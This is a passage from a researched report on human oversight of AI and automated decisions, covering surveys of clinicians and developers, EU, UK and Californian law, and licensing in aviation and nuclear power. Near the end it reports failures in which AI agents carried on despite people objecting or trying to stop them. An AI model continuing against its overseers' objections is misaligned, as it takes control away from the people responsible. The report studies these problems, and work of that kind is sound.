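The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) was larger and asked a more precise question. The association, which represents US physicians, surveyed 1,692 of them between 15 January and 2 February 2026. Of these, 1,163 answered a question on how concerned they were about three groups losing skills.

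| Whose skills | Physicians who chose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of concern |
|---|---|
| Current medical students and residents | 70% |
| Their colleagues | 40% |
| Themselves | 28% |

Many of the 77% of doctors in the Ipsos survey may reasonably have been thinking of trainees, so the figure probably doesn't show how many doctors fear for their own skills.

It is harder to explain why physicians worry more about their colleagues than about themselves, because the physicians in the survey are one another's colleagues. Some may have had only one or two careless people in mind, which is plausible because the median respondent worked in a practice of 26 physicians. People also tend to judge their own abilities generously, and physicians who do so may not think the warning applies to them.

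Physicians with less than ten years in practice were more often concerned about themselves (35%) than those with more than 30 years (21%). The less experienced physicians may have less skill to fall back on, or may expect to work with AI for longer.

### What people say about checking

In the Ipsos survey, 77% of clinicians said they verified AI output, and 73% were somewhat or very confident that they could tell whether an answer was clinically valid without consulting an outside source. That confidence looks optimistic given the experiments above, in which doctors missed most of the system's errors, although someone who is "somewhat confident" isn't claiming to catch every error.

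Programmers report checking even more often. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Jahan, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh from 6 to 16 June 2026, and 89.8% said they always or often verified AI-generated code before using it. Most of the research team work at a company in Dhaka.

Their other answers make this figure less reassuring. Only 3.6% said they rarely or never verified the code, but 10.2% chose "rarely validate" when asked later how they checked code before it went live. Fewer than half ran automated tests. Of all respondents, 63.5% agreed that developers may rely on AI-generated code without testing it properly, which suggests that many thought other people were less careful than they were.

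"Verify" can also mean very different amounts of work. One programmer told the interviewers about generating some 65,000 lines of code in five days. After two weeks of review, the programmer still hadn't opened some of the files. Someone in that position could honestly report verifying AI code without knowing what some of it contains.

People who check one part of an agent's work may skip another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a university study, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. These agents write code and also ask for permission to take actions such as running a command or opening a file. A command can delete data without leaving any trace for a reviewer to find in the finished code.

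Developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code were not clearly more careful about approving actions. Of these 105 developers, 61% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, and the difference may be due to chance.

Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Among developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such awareness. The difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they might need to do because heavy users could both hear about more problems and approve more actions. This suggests that a company shouldn't expect much from circulating a list of incidents, though it doesn't mean that awareness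 makes people careless.

Most of these developers found agents worthwhile, and 83% said that agents reduced their workload. But half of the whole sample both reported a reduced workload and rated at least five of ten supervision activities, such as reviewing code they hadn't written, as very or extremely demanding. Most (69%) also agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents produced.

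### When people think critically about AI output

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) studied what makes people scrutinise AI output. The team, from Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants described 936 tasks they had done with AI and said they had thought critically about 59% of them.

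Participants also rated their confidence in the AI for each task on a five-point scale. Each additional point was associated with roughly half the odds of reporting critical thinking. For example, a participant with a 75% chance of reporting critical thinking on one task would have about a 60% chance on a task where she was one point more confident in the AI, and 43% where she was two points more confident, other things being equal. Each additional point in participants' confidence in their own ability was associated with about 30% higher odds.

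This fits the worry that people who trust a system stop checking it, but it doesn't show that trust was the cause. People may be confident in AI on easy tasks that need little thought, and the statistical model had no separate measure of task difficulty or importance. It is also sensible to think less about a social media post than about a legal document.

The participants' explanations are useful because they call for different remedies:

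- *Trust or reliance on AI*: 83 of the 319 mentioned this. Some assumed that the AI was competent at simple tasks, and others doubted that they could do better themselves.
- *Difficulty inspecting the output*: 58 mentioned this, including people who didn't know the subject well enough to judge an answer.
- *Lack of time*: 44 mentioned this. A sales representative had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job, and used AI precisely to save time.
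- *Someone else's responsibility*: 11 didn't see critical thinking as part of their job. One used AI to write marketing pages that another part of the team would verify.

A critical thinking course might help the second group if it covered their subject, but it would do nothing about the sales representative's quota. The marketing team's arrangement is fine if the colleagues who are supposed to verify the pages do so, but dangerous if they assume the writer already has.

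### What employers want, and what staff expect

Employers say they want people who can overrule AI, but many doubt that their staff feel able to. People Matters, a trade outlet for personnel managers, reports on a 2026 IBM survey of 8,800 full-time employees and 1,500 personnel chiefs and other senior workforce executives. IBM sells AI systems and advice on introducing them, so it benefits if companies decide they need to redesign work around AI.

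Seventy-one per cent of the personnel chiefs called the ability to supervise, validate and override AI output the most essential skill in the workforce, while only 29% of employees ranked judgement as a top priority. The gap is hard to interpret because "judgement" is a much vaguer term than supervising and overriding AI. Employees who spend all day correcting a chatbot might not have thought of that work as judgement.

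41% of personnel chiefs believed employees might not feel safe challenging or overriding an AI recommendation, though this is their impression of their staff and may be wrong. Among employees, 43% thought they were likely to be blamed when an AI-related decision went wrong. An employee who expects blame may find it safer to follow the system than to override it, since she can then at least point out that it recommended the decision.

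Many organisations also leave it unclear who is supposed to decide. According to People Matters, only 26% of organisations had clearly defined which tasks people lead, which AI assists with and which AI carries out. Those that had reported 18% less risk and 20% better quality. This is poor evidence that clear roles cause better results, since well-run companies may be more likely both to define roles and to do good work.

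Hospitals seem to have a similar problem. In the Ipsos survey, 27% of clinicians knew of a published policy on generative AI at their organisation. Of these, 22%, or about 6% of all the clinicians surveyed, said the policy set out the responsibilities of clinicians and AI tools. Some of the others may work under policies they haven't read, but clinicians can't rely on a policy they have never seen when they want to reject a recommendation.

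### What patients and the public want

Whether people want a human decision-maker depends a good deal on how the question is asked. In the Ipsos survey, 89% of patients thought it important for human experts to validate AI-generated medical content, but 48% were comfortable with AI making a diagnosis and recommending treatment completely on its own, and 57% with it deciding on insurance coverage. If the same patients answered both of the medical questions, at least 37% thought expert validation important and were also comfortable with AI diagnosing on its own.

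These answers don't necessarily contradict each other. A patient may want experts to test a system thoroughly before a hospital uses it but not need a doctor to review every result, which would be a preference for systemic oversight over a human in the loop. People may also say yes to human experts because it sounds prudent. The survey included only 254 patients, all recruited from online panels, so it is weak evidence about the public as a whole.

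Among men, 61% found autonomous diagnosis acceptable, compared with 36% of women, so a hospital that designed its procedures for the average patient would misjudge what many of its patients accept.

Knowing more about AI may not make people steadily better at judging when to rely on it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military uses of AI, tested this in 2024 with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants received advice while doing an identification task in a national security scenario. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to AI. People with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. If individuals follow the same pattern as they learn, a brief public information campaign could move some people from trusting AI too little to trusting it too much. But the researchers compared different people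 and did not teach anyone about AI, so they could not measure the effect of a course.

A person subject to an automated decision has to notice that a system was involved, ask for the reasons for the decision, and contest it if they are bad. This takes more specific knowledge than a general understanding of AI. Laws in some places give her rights to an explanation or to human review, but she has to know enough to use them.

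Noticing an automated decision is the most difficult step to study, because people can't report one they didn't recognise. To find out how many people notice, researchers would have to compare their answers with an organisation's records of which decisions its software made. Clear labels would make this first step easier, and 64% of patients in the Ipsos survey said labelling the use of AI in their care would help.

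Even if only a moderate share of people drop out at each step, few end up contesting a decision. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 1,000 applicants. If 40% of them realise software was involved, half of those ask for reasons, and half of those who ask contest the refusal, only 100 people complain. An organisation that estimated its errors from complaints would miss 900 of the 1,000, and the people it missed would probably be those with the least time, confidence or command of the language.

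### Why people may not notice their own decline

Many workers believe AI is already weakening their skills. In IBM's survey, 60% of employees were concerned about losing skills to AI, and three-quarters of those, or 45% of all employees, said the loss had begun. Among the programmers surveyed by Jahan and colleagues, 64.2% selected skill degradation or reduced problem-solving as a challenge they had experienced. The same share said AI had significantly helped them learn new things. Both can be true, since someone can learn a new programming language while getting worse at finding faults.

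These figures rely on people noticing changes in their own skills, which they may be unable to do. The psychologist Brooke Macnamara and colleagues argued in 2024 that AI assistance could speed up skill loss and hinder skill development without the user being aware of it. People judge their ability largely by their results, and a good assistant keeps the results good even if the user's skills decline, as the accountants' program did until their firm withdrew it.

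People can even be wrong about whether AI helps or hinders them. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Becker and colleagues in which developers working on their own projects took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. Speed should be easier to judge than skill, because people can time their work.

In August 2026, Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, where several of the researchers work. They warn that developers could become "hollow orchestrators" who approve work they can no longer judge. Their survey can't show how common this is, because they asked what AI now enabled people to do that they couldn't do before, which invites accounts of new abilities rather than lost ones. Developers who had lost the judgement to see what was wrong with their new projects might also describe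 them more enthusiastically.

Self-reports can also exaggerate loss. Someone who has read a lot about deskilling may blame AI for an ordinary bad week, or tick "skill degradation" only because the survey lists it. A programmer who never learned to trace a fault might describe this as losing a skill.

AI can also fill in online surveys, and researchers might count its answers as developers' opinions. Wu and colleagues kept only 203 of the 583 submissions they received. They removed most of the others because the respondents had finished implausibly fast, and five because the respondent identified itself as a bot or language model. One rejected answer began "A strong survey response would be:".

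A survey could measure whether overseers notice their own skills declining if it included a test. Researchers would ask overseers to predict how many errors they could find without the system, then give them cases with known errors and compare their scores with their predictions. Repeating this every year would show whether the predictions fell along with the scores. If scores fell but predictions didn't, employers would know they couldn't rely on staff to ask for retraining.

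## Laws that require a competent human overseer

In 1978, France barred its courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that assessed someone's behaviour. In *Explaining automated decision-making*, Rijo (2026) traces today's European rule to that statute. Early laws dealt with whether a person took part in the decision at all. Newer ones, above all the EU's AI Act, also require that person to be competent, but they include nothing like the tests that airline pilots and reactor operators must pass.

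### When a decision counts as automated

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 restricts decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on them. Losing a social benefit is a legal effect. The regulation's examples of similarly significant effects are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention.

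An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if a law authorises it, or if she explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, she can ask for a human to intervene, express her view and contest the result.

Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017, a company cannot escape these rules by paying someone to approve every output. Human involvement must be meaningful rather than token. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

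The Court of Justice of the EU extended the rule in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau Schufa. A lender had refused a woman a loan, and she wanted to know how Schufa had calculated her score. Schufa replied that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman could not have obtained an explanation, because the lender didn't know how Schufa had calculated the score and Schufa would have had no duty to tell her.

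This is a sensible legal response to automation bias, since a clerk who always follows a score adds no judgement of her own. But the court set no threshold for drawing "strongly" on a score, and the rate at which people agree with a system can't provide one. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the EDPS, the data protection watchdog for the EU's own institutions, cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. If the system was right 95% of the time, officers who caught every error would also have agreed with it in 95% of cases. An auditor would have to check whether officers overrode the system when it was wrong to distinguish them from officers who overrode it at random.

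In February 2025, the Court of Justice also made it easier to obtain an explanation of an automated decision. According to Rijo, an organisation has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If it considers these a trade secret, it must put that claim to an authority or a court instead of refusing to answer. Three months later, an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to provide such an explanation.

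The largest case under Article 22 was legally simpler because the regulator found that no person had taken part in the decisions. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost 825 million euros in August 2026, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) reports that the case began with a complaint on behalf of 171 French drivers. Uber's software had suspended drivers it flagged for fraud and permanently blocked those with persistently low ratings, and the company hadn't properly told them that the decisions were automated. Uber said it had ended both practices by 2022 and now has people review suspensions, according to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026). The law firm Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight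 On Automated Decision Making* (2026) notes that Uber has appealed. The fine gives other companies a strong reason to add a human reviewer, but the case doesn't clarify how much that reviewer has to do.

### Meaningful involvement in Britain and California

Britain reversed the EU's default on 5 February 2026. Companies there may now automate significant decisions if they tell the person about the decision, let her make her case, give her access to a human and allow her to contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Mills & Reeve point out that this more permissive law wouldn't necessarily have made Uber's process legal.

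These safeguards apply only if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. If a company can show that a recruiter meaningfully reviewed an application, the applicant has no right under these provisions to a second human review. A company that finds the safeguards expensive therefore has a reason to describe a weak review as meaningful.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the subject on 31 March 2026, ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The law firm Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* reports that human involvement has to be active and not tokenistic, as in earlier guidance. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* describes two clarifications about which decisions the rules cover:

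- *Fixed rules*: software that merely applies a rule a person has already set, such as refusing a certain type of payment card, falls outside them.
- *Uneven effects*: freezing a bank account may be a nuisance to one customer and a disaster for another. A company that can't confidently tell these customers apart should give all of them the safeguards.

The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May and had indicated that final guidance on automated decisions would follow in the summer. The guidance was probably still not final on 13 November, when the ICO's advertising report, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), described it as "forthcoming". A statutory code of practice should follow in 2027 at the earliest. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, courts will have to take the code into account, which gives it more weight than guidance.

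The ICO also spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 about how they review applications, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* (A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* says "over 30"). The ICO concluded that many employers who automate recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions, and Chambers adds that they didn't realise this.

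An employer could easily make this mistake. Suppose that software rejects 800 of 1,000 applicants and a recruiter carefully reads the other 200 applications. Nobody looks at the 800 rejections, so she never sees a good applicant whom the software wrongly rejected. She may still sincerely say that a human makes the hiring decisions, because she exercises real judgement on the applications she reads.

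The words "many" and "probably" don't give a measured rate, and the 30 employers who agreed to talk to the regulator may not be typical. However, ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to other evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The regulator now expects employers to tell candidates how to request a human review and to test for bias regularly, with monthly reviews, according to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*. The monthly reviews may do more to reduce discrimination than closer reading of single applications, since the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment didn't stop it when deciding individual cases.

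California's privacy regulator defines human involvement more exactly. The person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The regulator's rules impose duties on automated decisions from 1 January 2027. In September 2026, the state also adopted a law on dismissals decided by AI alone, a year after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill on automated management. How much any such law protects workers depends on what counts as a human decision. If a manager can comply by clicking "confirm" beside a list of names, an employer can keep using the same system to dismiss the same people.

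### What the AI Act requires of an overseer

The EU's AI Act goes into more detail about the overseer. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, which include many of those used in recruitment, education, credit and law enforcement, and AI in some regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things an overseer must be able to do. The table applies them to a radiologist using bleeding-detection software.

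| The overseer must be able to | For the radiologist | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | She knows that the software misses more bleeds in the ventricles than elsewhere | How many of its errors she has to catch |
| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows she may accept "no bleeding" too readily | Whether she can resist the tendency |
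| Interpret the output correctly | She knows what the probability and the heat map mean | Whether she can tell a right output from a wrong one |
| Decide not to use the system, or override it | She reports a bleed that the software missed | How much time she has, and whether overriding gets her into trouble |
| Intervene or stop the system safely | She switches it off and reads the list unaided | Whether she can still read scans well without it |

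These duties fall on the provider, who must supply a system that makes the five things possible, "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider can comply by designing a clear screen and writing good instructions, even if the radiologist who uses them is exhausted or badly trained.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises this division of duties, arguing that concentrating on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that a duty to enable awareness is hard to enforce. An inspector can check that the manual warns about automation bias, but can't easily establish whether the overseer had the warning in mind while working. Awareness also may not be enough, since the pilots who shut down a healthy engine in a simulator did so despite knowing better.

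The rule for remote biometric identification, which can pick a person out of a crowd by her face, is stricter. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Suppose each catches 35% of false matches, about the best rate in the experiments described earlier. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both accept a false match is 0.65 × 0.65, or 42%, so together they stop 58%. If the same lookalikes fool both, the second person adds much less. EU or national law can waive the requirement for police, border and asylum authorities where it considers two checks disproportionate, though a false match there may lead to an arrest.

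The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, in this example the hospital, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support. But it does not define competence or set a minimum amount of practice. The deployer also remains free to organise its own staff when it carries out the provider's oversight measures.

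Deployers have other duties under Article 26 that could help detect bad oversight. They must monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and tell people when a listed high-risk system helps make decisions about them. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If the logs record overrides, a hospital could count them and check a sample against later diagnoses. Six months of records would not show a skill fading over three years, so a hospital looking for such a decline would have to keep its results for longer.

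### How the 2026 amendment changed the duties

The EU amended the Act before most of these duties applied. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July. It is Regulation 2026/1744 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

One amendment to the *EU AI Act* relaxed its AI literacy requirement, which covers more people than the competence requirement for overseers but demands less of them. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now take measures to support the development of that literacy, but don't have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The legislators explained that a strict duty didn't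 suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular.

The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) says companies should record their training but needn't certify anyone's competence. The duty is now weaker, though the earlier wording, "to their best extent", already left plenty of room for poor training. The amendment left the competence requirement in Article 26 unchanged, as Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows. That requirement matters more for overseers, since a general course in AI can't teach someone to recognise a ventricular bleed.

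The delay may have a larger effect than the new wording. The high-risk rules, including Articles 14 and 26, now apply from these dates:

- *2 December 2027*: systems for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The original date was 2 August 2026.
- *2 August 2028*: AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.
- *2 August 2030*: high-risk systems intended for public authorities that were already on the market or in service before the rules began to apply.

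For older systems outside the public sector, the rules apply only if the design changes significantly after the relevant date. An employer that installs a recruitment system in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design could avoid Article 26 for as long as the system is in use. Many AI systems need frequent updates, so this exemption may not last long, but it gives companies a reason to install systems early and postpone major improvements.

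Meanwhile, overseers may be losing skill. In the illustrative model described earlier, an expert's skill at 90% automation would fall to 0.27 over the 16-month delay if the monthly rate is 10%, or to 0.75 if it is 2%. Nobody knows which rate is more accurate for a recruiter or a loan officer. Employers can find out before December 2027 by testing staff now, while many staff have recently done the work by hand.

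### Twelve assumptions about overseers

The EDPS report, which the supervisor presents as a technical analysis and not as legal interpretation, lists mistaken assumptions that can make an oversight rule look stronger than it is. There are twelve, in three groups:

- *About the technology*: the system will stay within the conditions its designers expected; it will hand over to a person when a case is unusual.
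- *About people working with it*: automation doesn't influence their judgement; a decision isn't automated if someone supervises it; overseers have real authority; people and machines together do better; overseers have adequate means of overriding; explanations improve oversight; and oversight can make up for a poor system.
- *About the overseers themselves*: they know what to do, they are able to do it, and they have fitting intentions.

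Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm in Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. The rules provided for human oversight by letting advisers change the result, but advisers had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

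Article 26 would address some of these failures, because an adviser who may not override lacks authority and one with no time lacks support. The AI Act also has other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality, so it does not depend on oversight alone to rescue a bad system. It relies more heavily on the idea that better interpretation tools help. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians in which wrong recommendations did harm when they came with simple, easy-to-follow explanations. Providers therefore have to test whether an explanation helps people reject wrong outputs, not only whether users find it clear.

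The EDPS chose its examples to illustrate how each assumption can be false, so they don't show how often it is. Oversight doesn't always fail, since child-welfare staff in Allegheny County often overrode wrong scores, but legislators can't assume that these staff are typical.

### Professions that test their overseers

Pilots and reactor operators supervise highly automated systems, and regulators have specified in detail what both must be able to do. The table compares the main US rules with the AI Act.

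| | Airline captain | Reactor operator | Overseer under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges competence | A check pilot or examiner whom the FAA approves | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission at first, then mainly the plant under the commission's rules | The deployer |
| Content of the test | Set manoeuvres and emergencies | A written exam and an operating test, including alarms and instrument readings | None specified |
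| Frequency | A check every 12 months, plus a further check or simulator training every six | An operating test every year and a written exam at least every two | None specified |
| Recent practice | Three take-offs and landings in 90 days | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in each quarter | None specified |
| After a gap in practice | Regains currency under a check pilot or in an approved simulator | At least 40 hours on shift under supervision | None specified |

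The intervals for captains are the standard ones, but an airline can agree on a different programme with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The figures for reactor operators come from the commission's long-standing licensing rules. An operator's licence lasts six years and qualifies her to run only the plant she was examined on.

The practice requirements can be met with little hands-on practice. A captain can satisfy the 90-day rule and spend the rest of every flight on autopilot. A reactor operator can spend the seven required shifts watching a plant that runs perfectly, which is the situation Bainbridge worried about. The regular tests partly make up for this because they make people respond to faults they might not meet in years of normal work.

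The FAA has also tried to get pilots to fly by hand more often. In 2013, after finding an increase in handling errors, it issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to promote manual flying when conditions allow, and it added advice on training in 2017. Airlines can decline to follow these recommendations, but since 2019 their pilots have had to train in simulators to recover from a full stall and to fly by hand with unreliable airspeed, the combination that the crew of Air France 447 faced.

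A test maintains the skills it covers. The pilots Casner and colleagues studied were subject to these checks, yet most navigated badly by radio beacon. A legislator who copied the aviation model would have to choose the test's contents carefully and revise them as the system changed. Otherwise, overseers would keep practising for the failures of an older version.

Licensing overseers the way control room operators are licensed would be expensive. There are relatively few control rooms, their operators do similar work, and each plant can afford a simulator. The AI Act, by contrast, covers teachers who use software to mark exams, bank staff who assess loans and border officers, and no single exam would suit them all. Aviation's good safety record doesn't prove that licensing made flying safer, because aircraft and procedures improved at the same time. Still, an employer can use the basic method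 without a licence or a simulator, by testing overseers once a year on past cases with known answers.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green thinks legislators have put too much trust in overseers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials could override the algorithm, and others required human involvement to be meaningful. He found little evidence that people could do what any of these policies expected of them.

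His more original argument is that an oversight rule can make things worse. When an agency wants to use an algorithm that critics consider inaccurate or unfair, it can reply that an official will review every result, which makes the objection much weaker. If the official can't detect the errors, people suffer the same harm, but the agency has obtained approval for a system that it might otherwise have had to improve or abandon. The official who signed a bad decision is also easy to blame when it comes to light.

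Green proposes to reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for this kind of decision at all and provide evidence that its planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case before the agency could go ahead. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this as a move from human to institutional oversight and recommends it for the AI Act. Under such a rule, Australian officials would have had to defend Robodebt's legal basis in public before sending any letters.

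The Allegheny County case is a reason to doubt Green's pessimism about people, but it barely weakens his proposal. An agency with staff that good could run a trial, publish the results and get approval. His rule would mainly obstruct agencies that have no such evidence.

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that overseers may do more than catch errors. They may also give reasons, take responsibility or treat the person affected with dignity. Someone who has lost her benefits may want to explain herself to a person, even one who is no more accurate than the software. This is a legitimate purpose, and a trial that only counted errors would not measure it. But a legislator with this purpose should say so, because a caseworker who listens kindly may still approve a wrong calculation.

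Green's test could also protect bad existing practice. If an agency must prove that a new system and its overseers work, but the officials who now decide alone face no such test, the public may be left with the less accurate process. The obvious remedy is to test the current process on the same cases.

Evidence gathered before the launch also goes out of date as the overseers who took part in the trial leave or fall out of practice. Johann Laux, whose 2023 proposal the EDPS summarises, assumes that overseers will sometimes be mistaken or biased and suggests six principles: justification, periodic mandates, collective decisions, limited powers, accountability in court and transparency. Periodic mandates mean that auditors and review panels serve for a limited time or rotate, so they don't grow too close to the body they check. But rotation may remove someone just as she has learned where the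 system tends to fail. Laux also wants organisations to publish the results of tests of their oversight, which would let outsiders see whether that oversight was getting worse.

### What legislators have to decide

A legislature has to decide which decisions a system may make before it can set useful requirements for the overseer. The EU generally forbids machines from making significant decisions alone, with exceptions, whereas Britain generally allows it, with safeguards. Both approaches work badly when a person formally reviews a decision but can't really judge it. For such decisions, the legislature can require a better system, an audit of many cases together, or a return to human decision-making.

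If the law requires a competent overseer, it needs a measurable definition of competence. An employer should at least know what share of the system's errors the overseer catches, how often she rejects a correct answer, and how well she does the task without the system. Acceptable figures will differ between a music service and a cancer clinic, so a regulator could set them for each use, weighting errors by the harm they cause.

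Testing how well an overseer catches wrong outputs requires many cases. Suppose she sees 20 wrong outputs and catches 12, or 60%. Her true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. If she catches 60 out of 100, the range narrows to between 50% and 70%. If the pass mark were 12 out of 20, someone whose true rate was exactly 60% would fail about four times in ten. When the system errs in 2% of cases, an overseer would have to review about 1,000 ordinary cases to see 20 errors, so the examiner has to add known errors to the test. Measuring a whole department is much easier than measuring one person, and may be enough for many uses.

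Someone also has to run the test. The deployer knows the work best, but a bad result would cost it money, and the provider wants to sell the system. The EU's conformity assessments take place before a system goes on the market, when its overseers may not have been hired yet. The 2026 amendment lets the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, appoint independent auditors, but only for systems within its jurisdiction. As a practical compromise, deployers could test their overseers with cases that an independent body supplies, and inspectors could repeat some of the tests.

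Legislators need technical advice on this, and the advice they have is mostly about AI. Under the AI Act, the Commission selects a scientific panel for its expertise in AI, mainly to advise on general-purpose models. An adviser who can evaluate a model won't necessarily know how long a person can concentrate or how quickly she loses a skill. Psychologists, human-factors engineers and people who do the work should help officials draft the rules. They could start with the guidelines that the Commission has to write on applying Articles 14 and 26. These could set out a sample test for one common use, such as screening job applications, before the duty takes effect in December 2027.

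## Tests of designs, training and work rules that support overseers

A useful test of an overseer checks whether she can do the work herself, knows how the system fails, and knows when to trust her own answer over the system's. Employers can also test whether she has the time and authority she needs to act.

| What the overseer needs | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Skill in the task itself | She works through past cases with known answers while the system is off |
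| Knowledge of how the system fails | Before seeing the output, she picks out the cases the system is likely to get wrong |
| Judgement of when to trust herself | She answers, sees the system's answer and decides again. The examiner counts the right answers she keeps and the wrong ones she corrects |
| Time and authority to act | The examiner slips a wrong output into an ordinary shift and follows what happens to her override |

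Testing whether overseers have enough time and authority to intervene really tests their employer, since an override may come too late or a manager may reverse it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 failures involving people and AI agents. In 60 of them, the problem was visible but nobody had a real chance to stop the agent in time. In another 42, someone tried to stop the agent or take over and failed, most often because the agent carried on despite the objection. A more skilled overseer would probably have done no better in these cases.

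Experience of using AI is a poor substitute for skill in the task. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) had 36 people oversee a coding agent on six short Python tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks. The researchers had warned everyone that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. Beginners in Python resolved 17% of theirs, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact rates are uncertain.

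Participants' confidence was almost useless for judging whether they had missed a defect. After missing one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen people caught one hidden defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they caught. Asking an overseer whether she checked a case less carefully than usual might therefore tell an employer more than asking how sure she is.

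### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A designer can make people think before they accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified this ingredient correctly in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Before seeing the suggestion, others had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button. The researchers call these steps cognitive forcing functions.

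| Participants who chose the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Advice after an extra step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

On meals where the AI was wrong, the extra steps more than tripled the share of right answers, but people working without AI still did much better on those meals. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the extra steps also made people reject more good advice. The figures imply that when the AI was right, about 67% of participants with an extra step chose the right ingredient, compared with 72% of those who saw the advice immediately. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so this small loss offset most of the gain. An extra step is therefore most useful when accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

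People dislike designs that slow them down. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) notes that participants in the meal experiment gave the lowest ratings to the designs that best reduced overreliance. At work, people might find ways around such designs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a compulsory step can improve average results in an experiment while experienced reviewers learn to enter meaningless text to get past it. It recommends adding steps selectively instead of before every approval. For example, a hospital could require an independent reading only for the kinds of scan on which its software often fails.

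### Explanations and displays

The evidence on whether explanations help people catch errors is discouraging. The participants who answered correctly in only 8% of the cases the AI got wrong had all seen explanations. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, explanations also failed to protect clinicians from biased advice. A wrong answer can come with a reasonable explanation, so the explanation has to point the overseer to something she can check herself.

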